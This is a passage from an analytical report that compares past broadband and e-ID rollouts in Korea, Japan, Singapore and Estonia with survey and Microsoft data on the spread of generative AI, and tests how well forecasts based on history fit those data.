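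Verify used several competing companies to check people's identities, so competition among suppliers didn't guarantee success. It could do little for users who had nowhere to use their verified identity. Someone forecasting e-ID adoption from Estonia alone would have had no warning that a government service could be on course to miss its target by almost 80%, as Verify was.

### Comparing the conditions

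The table compares each case with the conditions people most often credit with fast adoption. "Unclear" means the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

| Case | Speed | Existing infrastructure | Rival suppliers | Low price | Strong first use | Compulsion or default | Training | Political continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, broadband | Half of homes in 4 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Games, schoolwork | No | Yes | Yes |
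| Japan, broadband to 2000 | 0.2 lines per 100 people | Yes | Blocked by NTT | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Japan, broadband from 2001 | 17.6 per 100 by 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cheap phone calls | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Singapore ONE | Half of homes in 7 years | Yes | Weak | Not at first | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Australia, national network | 11 years to build | Partly | Retail only | Unclear | Unclear | Old lines closed | Unclear | No |
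| Estonia, e-ID | 4% of cardholders after 5 years, 71% after 14 | Yes | No | Yes | Bank transfers, later | Card compulsory, use encouraged | Yes | Yes |
| Finland, e-ID card | Few cards | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Germany, e-ID | 25% of cardholders after 14 years | Yes | No | Yes | Few uses | Card common, PIN optional | Unclear | Unclear |
| UK, Verify | 3.6 million users, 25 million forecast | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |

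From strongest evidence to weakest, the conditions rank as follows:

1. Rival suppliers that can reach customers. Japan changed when newcomers got access to NTT's lines, Korea took off after Hanaro entered, and most of the statistical studies find that some form of competition matters. They disagree about which form. This evidence applies to broadband, not to e-ID.
2. Existing infrastructure. It makes coverage much quicker, as Singapore's two networks show. But slow rollouts had it as well, so it doesn't predict how fast people sign up.
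3. Low prices. Take-up rose as prices fell in Korea, Japan and Singapore. Much of this effect is hard to separate from competition, and free or cheap e-IDs often went unused.
4. Compulsion or default. Estonian e-ID use grew when banks restricted password cards, while Finland, Germany and the UK left people with easy alternatives. The comparison rests on few countries, and no study here estimates the effect statistically.
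5. A strong first use. Korea had one and Singapore lacked one. German survey answers also support this, but it's easy to identify the popular use after the event and much harder to do so beforehand.
6. Political continuity. Estonia had it and Australia didn't, but Singapore had it too, and Singaporeans were slow to sign up. It probably helps governments finish projects more than it persuades people to use them.
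7. Training. Korea and Estonia both trained large numbers of adults, but Korea's programme began after its boom had started, and Estonia's came years before most people used the e-ID.

Public funding would fall near the bottom of the ranking, because the studies conflict and governments often spend in response to slow adoption.

Large-scale adult training and the close partnership with banks that helped Estonia appear only in accounts of the successes. Slow countries may also have had training programmes, since researchers have described the famous rollouts in much more detail than the disappointing ones. Finland's voluntary card failed to catch on even though the country had only about five million people, so small size, another popular explanation for Estonia's success, was not enough by itself.

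## Did work, government and security keep up with fast adoption?

Half of Korean homes had broadband within about four years of the first commercial service, but shopping habits, small firms and medical law took much longer to adjust, in one case about three decades.

### Shops and small firms

In March 2001 almost half of Korean internet users had visited an online shop, but only 15% had bought anything, according to a government survey cited by Kelly and colleagues. Among those who hadn't, 32% had little confidence in the purchase, 21% feared fraud, 10% worried about security or privacy, and almost 10% said they had no internet at home. A faster network would have done little about the first three reasons, which all concern trust. *The Growth of Broadband Internet Connections in South Korea* also lists online retail among the challenges that remained after the boom. Online shops took under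 a tenth of Korean retail spending in 2010 and more than a quarter in 2020, so the shift to online shopping took roughly two decades.

Koreans moved share trading and banking online much sooner, and 11.3 million people used online banking at the end of 2001. A few banks and brokers could make that change for everyone, and they had no goods to deliver and customers who already trusted them with money. The government moved more than 80% of its own purchasing online by 2001, which was easier because a single large buyer can tell its suppliers how to bid.

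Small firms were slower to get online than large ones. In 2001, 47% of Korean firms with five to nine employees had any internet access, compared with 99% of those with more than a thousand. Kelly and colleagues put 57% of all Koreans online at about that time, so a very small firm was less likely to be online than the average Korean. Only about 10% of firms traded online, ranging from 8% of the smallest to 30% of the largest. Because many small firms couldn't afford their own IT staff, the government set up a scheme that gave those with fewer than 50 employees cheap computers, connections, online tax filing and training.

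The evidence from Singapore is less direct. In 2017, about twelve years after broadband reached half of homes, the government launched SMEs Go Digital to help small and medium-sized firms adopt basic software for tasks such as accounting and stock control. A government wouldn't subsidise such tools if most small firms already used them well, but we can't infer from this how far those firms lagged behind households.

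It is harder to tell when broadband affected productivity. Kelly and colleagues credit the information and communications industry with half of Korea's economic growth in 2000. But much of that growth came from making equipment, which accounted for a third of the country's exports, so the figure reveals little about how well other firms used it. Korean output per hour grew more slowly in the decade after the broadband boom than in the decade before. Growth usually slows as a country catches up with richer ones, so broadband may still have helped, but the slowdown suggests that any gain was too small or too gradual to stand out in national figures.

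### Do digital signatures save Estonia 2% of GDP?

The most quoted evidence that a state-led rollout changed a whole economy is the claim that digital signatures save Estonia 2% of its GDP every year. Andrus Ansip, a former Estonian prime minister, made the claim without giving a source when he was a vice-president of the European Commission (*Speech of Vice-President Andrus Ansip at the eGovernment*, 2015). A brochure from the country's promotional programme, e-Estonia (2024), gives the figure as "at least 2%".

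Other sources use the same figure differently. The Centre for Public Impact attributes the saving to shorter working time across all online government, and an Estonian writing for the British Council attributes it to 2.8 million hours saved by digital services. The Council of the EU's *Digital signatures are ready to become everyday practice in the EU* applies the figure to the whole European Union, promising savings of up to 2% of its GDP if everyone used e-signatures.

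*Estonia's radical transformation* (Kattel and Raudla, 2022) repeats the 2% of GDP claim and cites the Estonian government's own website. A likely origin is e-Estonia's claim on the same site that the e-ID and its signing software save people about five working days a year. Five days is 2% of a 250-day working year, and someone may have turned 2% of working time into 2% of GDP.

#### Checking the arithmetic

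The claim is testable because Vassil counted about 35 million digital signatures in 2014. About 620,000 people had jobs in Estonia at the time. If each saved five eight-hour days, the total would be 24.8 million hours, so each signature would have to save about 43 minutes:

620,000 × 40 hours ÷ 35 million signatures ≈ 0.71 hours

The best evidence on how much time a digital signature saves is thin. *Digiallkirja kasuteguri uuring & tasuvusanalüüs* (in Goudin), a 2011 study of the costs and benefits of digital signing, reports estimates that getting a document signed on paper took 15 minutes at the University of Tartu and 30 minutes at the engineering company Eltel Networks. At those rates, 35 million digital signatures would save between 0.75% and 1.5% of all the hours Estonians work.

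Even that estimate is probably too high. Signing on a computer also takes time, and one contract often carries two signatures, so counting savings per signature would count the same saving twice. People also use the signing code to approve bank payments and cast votes, which never involved a 15-page contract. Including printing and postage would increase the savings, but not enough to offset these overestimates.

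The time savings in other versions of the claim fall further short of 2%. The Centre for Public Impact pairs the 2% with 820 years of working time, but that is only about 0.13% of what 620,000 people work in a year. The British Council's 2.8 million hours is about 0.24%. Vassil also gives 2.8 million hours, but by mistake. He assumed that each of the 113 million queries people made in 2014 through X-Road, the state's data exchange system, saved 15 minutes, which gives 28 million hours.

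The corrected figure would be about 2.4% of working time, but this probably overstates the saving. The 113 million queries come to about 87 per resident, and residents would not otherwise have made 87 trips each to a government office in a year. Many queries come from officials who look something up because it now takes seconds. Vassil says the assumed saving of 15 minutes per query can't be checked against data, and also gives results for 5, 30 and 60 minutes. Drechsler's *Pathfinder* (2018), a critical essay on Estonia's reputation, calls a similar official figure of 840 years saved an "off-the-cuff calculation".

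Estimates for individual services are far smaller. *Measuring the impact of e-services*, by the Estonian think tank Praxis, puts the savings at about €504,000 for online voting in the 2011 parliamentary election, €1.9 million for the road administration's paperless services in 2011, and €726,000 for companies filing taxes online. These total €3.2 million. The European Commission's *eGovernment in Estonia* (2015) puts Estonia's 2013 GDP at €18.7 billion, so 2% would be €375 million, more than a hundred times as much. Praxis's figures cover only three services, but company tax filing is one of the busiest.

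In Norway, by comparison, Stø's *BankID saves society billions* (2025) reports that BankID, the e-ID most Norwegians use, brings an estimated net gain of NOK 1.77 billion a year from nearly a billion log-ins and signatures. That is about 0.03% of Norway's GDP, and Stø runs BankID, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Digdir, the Norwegian digitalisation agency, estimates in *Virkninger av Digitaliseringsdirektoratet sine fellesløsninger* that its shared services save private individuals 452,000 hours a year, or about five minutes per resident.

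Estonia's e-government savings are real but probably well below 1% of GDP. A more precise estimate isn't possible because, according to the Institute of Baltic Studies' *Impact assessment of the Estonian e-government services* (2022), most agencies never measured how long their services took before or after going online.

#### Productivity in Estonia

Estonia's overall productivity doesn't show a large gain either. According to the OECD, labour productivity grew impressively from the 1990s but slowed after the 2008 financial crisis. Use of the e-ID was growing fastest during that slowdown. Kattel and Raudla put output per employee slightly above two-thirds of the EU average.

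Firms that use more digital technology do seem to benefit. *Digital technology adoption, productivity gains in adopting firms and sectoral spill-overs*, a study of Estonian firms, finds that adopters of different technologies are consistently more productive. Well-run firms may be quicker to adopt, so they may have had some of that advantage already. If adoption caused the rest, the gains went mainly to individual firms that reorganised, and were too few or too small to raise average national productivity quickly.

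### Why an organisation takes longer than a household

A household that wants broadband makes one decision and perhaps waits for an engineer, while an organisation has to change many things that depend on each other, often with the agreement of people outside it. Estonia's parental benefit, which parents can claim online, is an example of such a change.

On paper, a parent would have to prove that the child exists and show what they earned before the birth. A clerk would check the documents, calculate the payment and file everything. To move this online, the state had to do several things:

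- **Give an online claim legal force.** The signature law did this in principle, but only a court ruling made officials comply.
- **Connect the records.** Every agency that held part of the information had to join X-Road and keep its records accurate enough for others to rely on.
- **Rewrite the procedure.** The old one told a clerk to inspect documents, and now there are none. In Vassil's description, an official takes part "if at all".
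- **Change the staff's work.** Staff who once handled every claim now deal mainly with those the system can't process, which are the difficult ones.
- **Keep another route open.** Drechsler reports that Estonia's Legal Chancellor, who also serves as ombudsman, insists that people must be able to live without digital services. An agency therefore has to run two procedures.

These steps depend on each other, so the slowest one limits the overall speed. Software is often the quickest. Query counts from Rahe, a former Estonian IT official, show how long it took agencies to build their work around shared data. X-Road launched in 2001, but agencies and users sent 7.8 million queries in 2004, 98 million in 2009 and 530 million in 2015. The annual total first reached half the 2015 level in 2013.

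In Estonia, services that depended on a face-to-face meeting were the last to go online. *enter e-Estonia* (Saue, 2018), a presentation from the country's e-Residency programme, listed marriage, divorce and selling a house as the only things people couldn't do digitally. *Government Digitization* (2025), by the Tallinn museum Vabamu, describes all public services as online by April 2025, 23 years after the first ID cards.

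Kattel and Raudla argue that digital government gave Estonians better access to public services but left the services themselves largely unchanged. Estonia ranked first in the EU for digital public services in 2022, but public satisfaction with health care and education was below the OECD average throughout the 2010s. During the pandemic, few people used the contact-tracing app, and poor digital service hampered the vaccination programme. Drechsler argues that digital government moves bureaucracy onto computers without reducing it.

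Korean health care shows how much legal authority matters, because two services with the same technology and equally well-connected patients spread at very different speeds. By early 2002 clinics and hospitals sent 77% of their insurance claims electronically, because one agency processed nearly 600 million claims a year and had a strong incentive to push for it. Remote consultations began as a pilot in 1994, but a fifty-year-old law allowed only face-to-face consultations, the national insurance scheme didn't cover remote ones, and doctors couldn't charge for them. Parliament didn't pass a law allowing them as a regular service until December 2025.

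### When the systems failed

Governments mostly improved security after something had gone badly wrong. For each failure, the table gives the time to the main repair from two starting points. The time from mass take-up shows how long people relied on a system before the state dealt with the problem, and the time from the failure shows how fast the state reacted once it couldn't ignore the problem. Mass take-up means half of homes for Korean broadband, half of tax returns for Estonia's online services and half of cardholders for its ID card. Choosing which repair counts as the main one is a judgement.

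| Failure | Mass take-up | Main repair | Time from take-up | Time from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, internet outage, January 2003 | 2002 | National monitoring centre, December 2003 | Under 2 years | 11 months |
| Korea, leaks of resident numbers, from 2008 | 2002 | Ban on online collection, 2012; right to a new number, 2017 | 10–15 years | 4–9 years |
| Korea, real-name rule, from 2007 | 2002 | Court struck it down, 2012 | 10 years | 5 years |
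| Estonia, cyberattacks, 2007 | About 2005 | National strategy, 2008 | About 3 years | 1 year |
| Estonia, ID card flaw, 2017 | 2013 | Remote update and blocking of old certificates, November 2017 | About 4 years | 2 months |
| Singapore, health data breach, 2018 | No clear date | Public inquiry's report, January 2019 | Unclear | 6 months |
| Korea, data centre fire, 2025 | No clear date | Services restored over the following months | Unclear | Months |

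#### Korea's outage

Korea had plenty of warning about its security problems. Reported hacking incidents rose from 572 in 1999 to 5,333 in 2001. A worldwide study of 11,322 computer security incidents from August 2001 to March 2002 found that 39% had passed through Korea, compared with 12% through the United States. Kelly and colleagues blame the combination of fast, always-on connections, which gave millions of homes the equivalent of a small server, and users with no training in security.

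A South Korean law that took effect in July 2001 set up a committee under the prime minister and security rules for critical systems. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software and flooded networks with traffic. Most of the country lost internet access for several hours. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. The law covered only systems on the government's list, so it couldn't make thousands of companies update their servers.

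#### Resident numbers and real names

Every Korean has a resident registration number that reveals their date of birth and sex, and until 2017 they could almost never change it. Websites routinely asked for it when people signed up. From 2007, a rule meant to reduce abuse also required the largest sites to verify commenters' identities, which gave them another reason to collect the numbers.

In 2008 hackers stole the details of more than 10 million customers of Auction, an online marketplace in South Korea. In 2011 they took the data of 35 million users of a portal and a social network run by SK Communications, when the country had about 50 million people. In 2014 it emerged that a contractor had copied the records of about 20 million people from three credit card companies.

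In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the real-name rule. It found no sign that the rule had meaningfully reduced illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites that didn't apply it. That month the government also barred online companies from collecting resident numbers, and it extended the ban to most other organisations in 2014. The number was the hardest part to fix, because banks, hospitals and agencies all used it to identify people. Victims of a leak could not apply for a new number until 2017.

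The social harms of heavy internet use followed a similar course. ITU (2003) described teenagers addicted to online games and a man who died after playing for three days in an internet café. The Korean government opened a counselling centre early on, but didn't restrict play until 2011, when it barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. It dropped the ban at the start of 2022.

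#### Estonia's quicker repairs

In April 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, attackers flooded the websites of Estonia's parliament, ministries, newspapers and banks with traffic for about three weeks. Estonia adopted a national cybersecurity strategy in May 2008, and NATO set up a cyber defence centre in Tallinn the same month.

The 2017 problem was potentially worse. At the end of August, researchers told the government that the chips in about 750,000 ID cards issued since October 2014 generated weak keys. An attacker with enough computing power could have worked out a cardholder's secret key and signed documents as that person. The government told the public within a week, and by the end of October people could update their cards from home. On 3 November it blocked the old certificates, and cardholders had until the end of March 2018 to update. Nobody is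 known to have exploited the flaw.

Estonia could repair its cards in two months because their design let the state cancel a key and issue another. Korean resident numbers had no such mechanism, so each leak did permanent damage. Estonia's government also controlled the whole system, while in Korea thousands of organisations had copies of the numbers. Estonians who couldn't use their card could often still log in with a phone or through a bank, the same alternatives that had slowed the card's adoption.

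#### Singapore's health records

In 2017, attackers broke into the network of SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics. Between late June and early July 2018, they copied the personal details of 1.5 million patients, more than a quarter of the population, and the prescriptions of 160,000 of them, including the prime minister. Staff noticed suspicious log-in attempts in June but didn't alert the national cybersecurity agency until 10 July.

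The public inquiry found that staff lacked the training to recognise the attack and that key people were slow to report it. Singapore had passed a cybersecurity law only months earlier. In 2017 the government had cut civil servants' work computers off from the internet to reduce the risk of such attacks, but it did the same for public hospitals only after the breach.

#### Korea's data centre fire

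The most recent failure happened despite long experience. On 26 September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon took more than 600 public systems offline, including postal banking and the main portal for official documents. Most were still down two weeks later. Civil servants lost about 858 terabytes of files from a shared storage service that had no outside backup. Three years earlier, a fire at a private data centre had cut off Kakao, the country's main messaging service, and led the government to demand better backups from companies.

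## How fast are people and firms adopting AI?

Estimates of how many Americans use AI differ by a factor of almost two. Microsoft estimates that 33% of Americans aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code on request) in the second quarter of 2026. In a survey by three economists, 62% of those aged 18 to 64 said they used one. Much of the gap arises because the two estimates count different things, as did the conflicting counts of Singapore's broadband users in 2001. Estimates for American firms range even more widely, from 18% to 78%, depending on whether they count firms or the people who work at them.

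### Microsoft's estimates by country

Microsoft's estimates are the most useful for comparing countries because Microsoft uses one method for 147 economies. They give the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each period. The figures for the first half of 2025 come from the Microsoft paper *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and those for the next two periods come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft released the figures for the second quarter of 2026 in September. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (2026) reports most of them, and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) adds those for the United States and Japan.

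| Economy | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The two news accounts disagree about the United Arab Emirates. IT之家 gives 70.1% for the second quarter, but that is Microsoft's figure for the first quarter, so the site probably repeated the old number.

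World AI adoption rose 1.5 percentage points from the second half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, and 1.0 point from the first quarter to the second. Measured between the midpoints of the periods, the first gain took four and a half months and the second took three. If each figure is an average over its period, adoption grew about 0.33 points a month both times and did not slow.

AI adoption slowed in Singapore from about 0.6 points a month to 0.3, as one might expect where nearly two-thirds of people already use AI. South Korea slowed only slightly, from 1.4 points a month to 1.2, and rose from 25th place to 12th in a year. Microsoft attributes this partly to models that are better at Korean.

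Microsoft publishes no estimate of AI adoption in Estonia because its method requires a population of at least two million. Its *AI Diffusion Report* puts adoption in Lithuania at 21.0% and suggests that Estonia is similar, citing Estonia's digital infrastructure and tech-savvy population. This is a guess based on reputation, and Estonia had much the same reputation when almost no one used the chips in its ID cards.

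In most countries, anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot, so internet access is a rough measure of AI's coverage. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the richer countries that Microsoft calls the Global North used AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. About 90% of people in the North were online, compared with 66% in the South. Among people with internet access, the shares using AI would be about 31% and 23%, so differences in internet access explain roughly two-fifths of the gap. The rest comes from lower take-up among people in the South who are already online.

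### From Windows data to a national share

Misra and colleagues start from the usage data that Windows computers send to Microsoft, which record visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's own Copilot. They turn these records into a national share in four steps:

1. They drop people who used their computer for less than 90 minutes in a month. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), the threshold applies to all tracked activity, not to time spent on AI. Somebody who asked a chatbot one question can therefore count as a user.
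2. They adjust countries where unusually few people share their data, by mixing in the global average. If people share data at half the average rate, the country's own figure and the global average get equal weight. A raw figure of 40% would become 30% if the global average were 20%.
3. They multiply the result by a factor for access to a computer or tablet. The best-equipped tenth of countries get a factor of 1, as if everybody there had a device, and the worst-equipped country gets 0.1.
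4. They add phone users, whom Windows data miss. They assume that the ratio of phone use to computer use is the same for AI as for web traffic in general, then subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both.

The phone adjustment could cause the largest error. Suppose 30% of people in a country use AI on a computer, and phones and computers carry equal web traffic. Misra and colleagues would then assume that 30% use AI on a phone and that the two habits are unrelated, so the overlap is 30% of 30%, or 9%, and the total is 30 + 30 − 9 = 51%. If exactly the same people used AI on both devices, the true share would be 30%. Misra and colleagues accept that the real overlap is probably larger and expect a slight overestimate, but in this example it could be as much as 21 percentage points.

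Other parts of the method push the estimates down. Mixing in the global average lowers the figures for high-use countries where few people share data, a particular problem in parts of Europe. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the measure leaves out AI features inside other software, such as office programs. The measure also covers only the services on Microsoft's list, which includes only one Korean chatbot, CLOVA X, so people who use only other Korean services aren't counted.

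Averaging over many months also makes the figures lag when use is changing fast. The 2025 paper reports 15.4% for China, although its three-month average for China had already reached 20% after the DeepSeek chatbot launched in January 2025.

Microsoft's estimates probably show the trend in a country's AI use more reliably than its level, because device ownership and web traffic change slowly. Comparing levels between countries is riskier, since the adjustments affect each country differently. The trend would also mislead if people moved their AI use from computers to phones, because Microsoft would record a fall in use that hadn't happened.

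### What Americans tell surveys

The best US series is *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, from a quarterly online survey of adults aged 18 to 64 run by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026). The share using generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The survey sets no minimum amount of use, so even light users count.

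The survey's adoption estimate is nearly twice Microsoft's, but the growth rates are closer. The survey share grew by 19% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while Microsoft's US estimate grew by 25% from the first half of 2025. People who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than average, and they can count AI features that Microsoft doesn't track. It's hard to say how much of the gap each explains.

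Nearly 90% of American AI users use it every week and about a quarter use it every day, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), which compares several surveys. If 62% of adults are users, around 55% of adults use AI weekly and 15% daily.

Use may also be levelling off among people who already know the tools. The polling company Ipsos found in *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* that just under six in ten Americans familiar with AI tools used chatbots often or sometimes, virtually unchanged since November 2025. This is compatible with the other survey, because an unchanged share would still mean more users if more people became familiar with the tools.

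#### Use at work

Surveys mostly show growing use of AI at work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows that the share of employed adults using generative AI for their job fell from 33.3% to 31.0% in late 2024, then rose every quarter to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports that 50% of employees used AI at work in a larger Gallup poll of 23,717 employees from February 2026, up from 21% in mid-2023. According to the Stanford lab, a third survey, by Hartley and others, found a recent decrease.

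Gallup's 50% includes many occasional users. Only 28% of employees used AI at least a few times a week, including 13% who used it daily. More than two in five users therefore used it less than a few times a week, some perhaps only a few times a year.

### More users, but the same time saved by each

The hours AI saves are a better guide than the number of users to how much it has changed people's work. Bick and colleagues ask workers who used generative AI in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) reports that savings rose from 1.6% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.2% a year later. Averaged over everyone with a job, 2.2% is about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week.

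Almost all of that rise came from an increase in the number of users. The share of workers using AI grew by a third over the same year, from 32.7% to 43.4%, and so did the hours saved:

1.62% ÷ 32.7% ≈ 4.9% of hours per user in early 2025

2.16% ÷ 43.4% ≈ 5.0% of hours per user in early 2026

A typical user therefore saved about two hours a week in both years, even though the models improved a lot between them. New users may save less time than experienced ones, which would hide some gains among people who started early. The savings are workers' own guesses, and nobody checks whether they spend the saved time on more work. But there is little sign in the series that the average user relied on AI much more in the later year.

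#### Agents

A small group of firms is increasing its AI use very fast, mainly through agents, and this doesn't show up in the average. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10% of its business customers by AI usage each month generate 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical firms. The size of this gap doesn't show much by itself, because firms selected for heavy use will always be well ahead of typical ones. It is more informative that the gap is widening as firms connect agents to their own data and tools. OpenAI sells these agents, and its data cover only its own customers.

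The clearest evidence on agents comes from programming. Developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, propose changes to a project by submitting pull requests, which the project's owners accept or reject. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, counted 83,000 pull requests associated with AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold rise, or a doubling about every two months. Total code uploads to the site grew by 78% over the year to the first quarter of 2026.

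These numbers measure output, and one programmer can run many agents at once, so pull requests can multiply while the number of people using agents grows much more slowly. A forecaster who treated the 28-fold rise as growth in the number of users would greatly overstate how many people had changed how they work.

### Why surveys of firms disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the US central bank, compares three surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau asks firms about their AI use, Bick and colleagues ask workers, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty asks senior executives. The Census Bureau appears twice below because its question changed that November, as the trade site TechInformed explains.

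| Survey | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | About 10% of firms | AI used in producing goods or services |
| Census Bureau, new question | 18% of firms | AI used in any business function |
| Bick and colleagues | 41% of workers | Generative AI used for one's job |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 54% of the labour force | People at firms that use large language models, the systems behind chatbots |
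| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78% of the labour force | People at firms that have adopted any AI |

Allen thinks the biggest cause of the differences is who the surveys sample and what unit they count. For example, suppose an economy has 90 firms of 10 people and 10 firms of 500 people. If 10% of the small firms and 80% of the large ones use AI, then 17 of the 100 firms use it, but those 17 firms employ 4,090 of the 5,900 workers, or 69%. The Census Bureau would report 17% and an executive survey weighted by employment would report 69%, and both would be correct.

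The Census Bureau has also changed the wording of its question. The old version would miss a factory that used AI to write job adverts, because the adverts aren't what it produces, while the new version includes it. The bureau judged the change large enough to start a new series, so part of the rise from 10% in the old series to 18% in the new one comes from the wording. Growth within the old series, which was 68% in the year to September 2025, is a safer measure of speed.

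Allen also suggests that managers and workers know different things. An executive may count a trial that most staff have never seen, while workers may use a chatbot their employer doesn't know about. Some respondents probably also overstate their use of AI because it sounds modern.

### Workers' use and employers' plans

Workers seem to be adopting AI faster than their employers are planning for it. *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a 2026 Microsoft survey in which 78% of AI users in Singapore recognised an urgent need to adapt to AI, but only 24% thought their leaders were clearly aligned on an AI strategy, close to the global average of 26%. Of the Singapore users, 66% said they were producing work they couldn't have created a year earlier. Microsoft surveyed only people who already used AI, so the results don't cover the rest of the workforce.

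Executives expect few additional firms to start using AI. The Stanford lab reports that, in a survey of senior executives in seven countries between May and July 2026, only 4% of firms on balance expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. Firms in most of the countries expected to use less generative AI but more of every other kind of AI. American, British and German firms expected the largest falls in generative AI use.

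The expected fall is hard to reconcile with the steady rise in workers' use. Early trials may have disappointed some executives, and others may expect to move from general chatbots to more specialised tools. Allen points out that executives also may not know how much their staff use AI. The forecast is probably a better guide to what firms intend to pay for than to how much workers will use AI.

Gallup finds that employees are more likely to use AI where their organisation has integrated it and managers support it. But keen staff may also push their managers to adopt AI, so this correlation can't show how much a firm could raise use by changing its policy.

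### Which AI figures to compare with the past rollouts

The closest equivalent to a household with broadband is a person who uses AI every week, because a family that pays about $30 a month for a connection presumably uses it often, while someone might try a free chatbot once and forget it. About 55% of adults in the United States use AI weekly. The 62% who use it at all are more like the Singaporeans who had used broadband anywhere, including at the office. For Singapore and South Korea, the nearest substitute is Microsoft's estimates, though they may include people who use AI less than weekly.

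Even weekly use isn't directly comparable with broadband figures, which count homes rather than adults. In a home with two adults who each have a 55% chance of using AI weekly, the chance that at least one does is about 80% if their habits are unrelated, and 55% if they always do the same thing. So AI has probably reached a larger share of American homes than of American adults, and comparing the 55% directly with broadband's share of homes understates AI's spread.

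Moving a government service online changes how the work is done, so the closest equivalent is a firm building AI into its processes. Only 11% of S&P 500 firms had done so deeply in 2025. The Census Bureau's 18% is a looser measure of adoption, more like the share of Korean firms with an internet connection in 2001, which was far higher than the share trading online.

The best measure of a service moving online is the share of cases handled online, such as the 92% of Estonian tax returns filed that way in 2010. The equivalent for AI would be the share of cases, such as insurance claims, that AI handles from start to finish. Programming comes closest to having such a figure, but Microsoft's report gives only the number of pull requests by agents, not their share of the total.

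## How well do forecasts based on past rollouts fit the AI data?

Forecasts of AI adoption based on the history of American household technologies are too slow by a factor of three or four, while those based on South Korea's broadband boom are roughly right for personal use of AI there. The precedent therefore matters a lot, and so does the method. Forecasters can extend the long-run trend in adoption times, borrow the curves of a few earlier technologies, use a standard model of how new products spread, or rely on the judgement of people close to the rollout.

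### Extending the long trend in adoption times

New technologies reached American homes faster and faster over the twentieth century. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures this using the share of US households that had technologies such as electricity, telephones and microwave ovens. For each technology that eventually reached 70% of households, Epoch AI calculated how many years it took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, and fitted a line at each level. The line for 70% falls from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000.

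The table extends these lines to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first two outcomes are Epoch AI's estimates of weekly ChatGPT use among Americans. The third is weekly use of any generative AI among adults aged 18 to 64, which was about 55% in mid-2026 according to the survey data.

| Level of adoption | Time the trend predicts | Date this implies | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 8 years | Late 2030 | Just under 2 years |
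| 30% | About 10.5 years | Spring 2033 | About 2.5 years |
| 50% | About 12 years | Late 2034 | 3.6 years or less |
| 70% | About 13 years | Late 2035 | Not yet |

The table's date for Americans reaching 30% looks too early. Epoch AI also reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users in April 2025 and that 15.7% of visits to the site came from the United States, which implies that about 23% of Americans used it then. The trend would still be far too slow even if Americans reached 30% a year later than the table shows.

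Most of the trend's error comes from predicting a slow start. Epoch AI found that the time to reach 10% of households had not fallen over the century, although the later stages had sped up. Early buyers of refrigerators and televisions had to wait for factories, shops and lower prices. Anyone with a phone or computer could try ChatGPT on the day it came out, so AI skipped most of a stage that had taken other technologies about eight years. The trend was closer on the next stage, predicting four years to go from 10% to 50% when Americans took roughly two.

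The choice of technologies may also have made the forecast too slow. Epoch AI left out the internet, probably the closest precedent for AI, because it had not reached 70% of households by 2005, when the historical data end. The 70% cutoff also excludes technologies that never caught on, but that should make the forecast too fast, so it can't explain why the forecast was too slow.

The trend also cannot continue forever. A straight line from 40 years in 1900 to 17 years in 2000 reaches zero around 2074, when people will still need some time to adopt new technology.

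Epoch AI separately forecast AI adoption by firms, fitting an S-curve to data from Ramp, a company that issues corporate credit cards. The share of US businesses paying for AI was approaching 40%, and the curve put it at about 80% by 2028. Epoch AI warns that Ramp's customers may be early adopters. The Census Bureau's survey supports this, finding that only 18% of firms used AI in any business function in late 2025. The forecast is also about twice the share at the time of fitting, and S-curves fitted to early data tend to level off at about twice the current level anyway.

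### Borrowing the curves of earlier technologies

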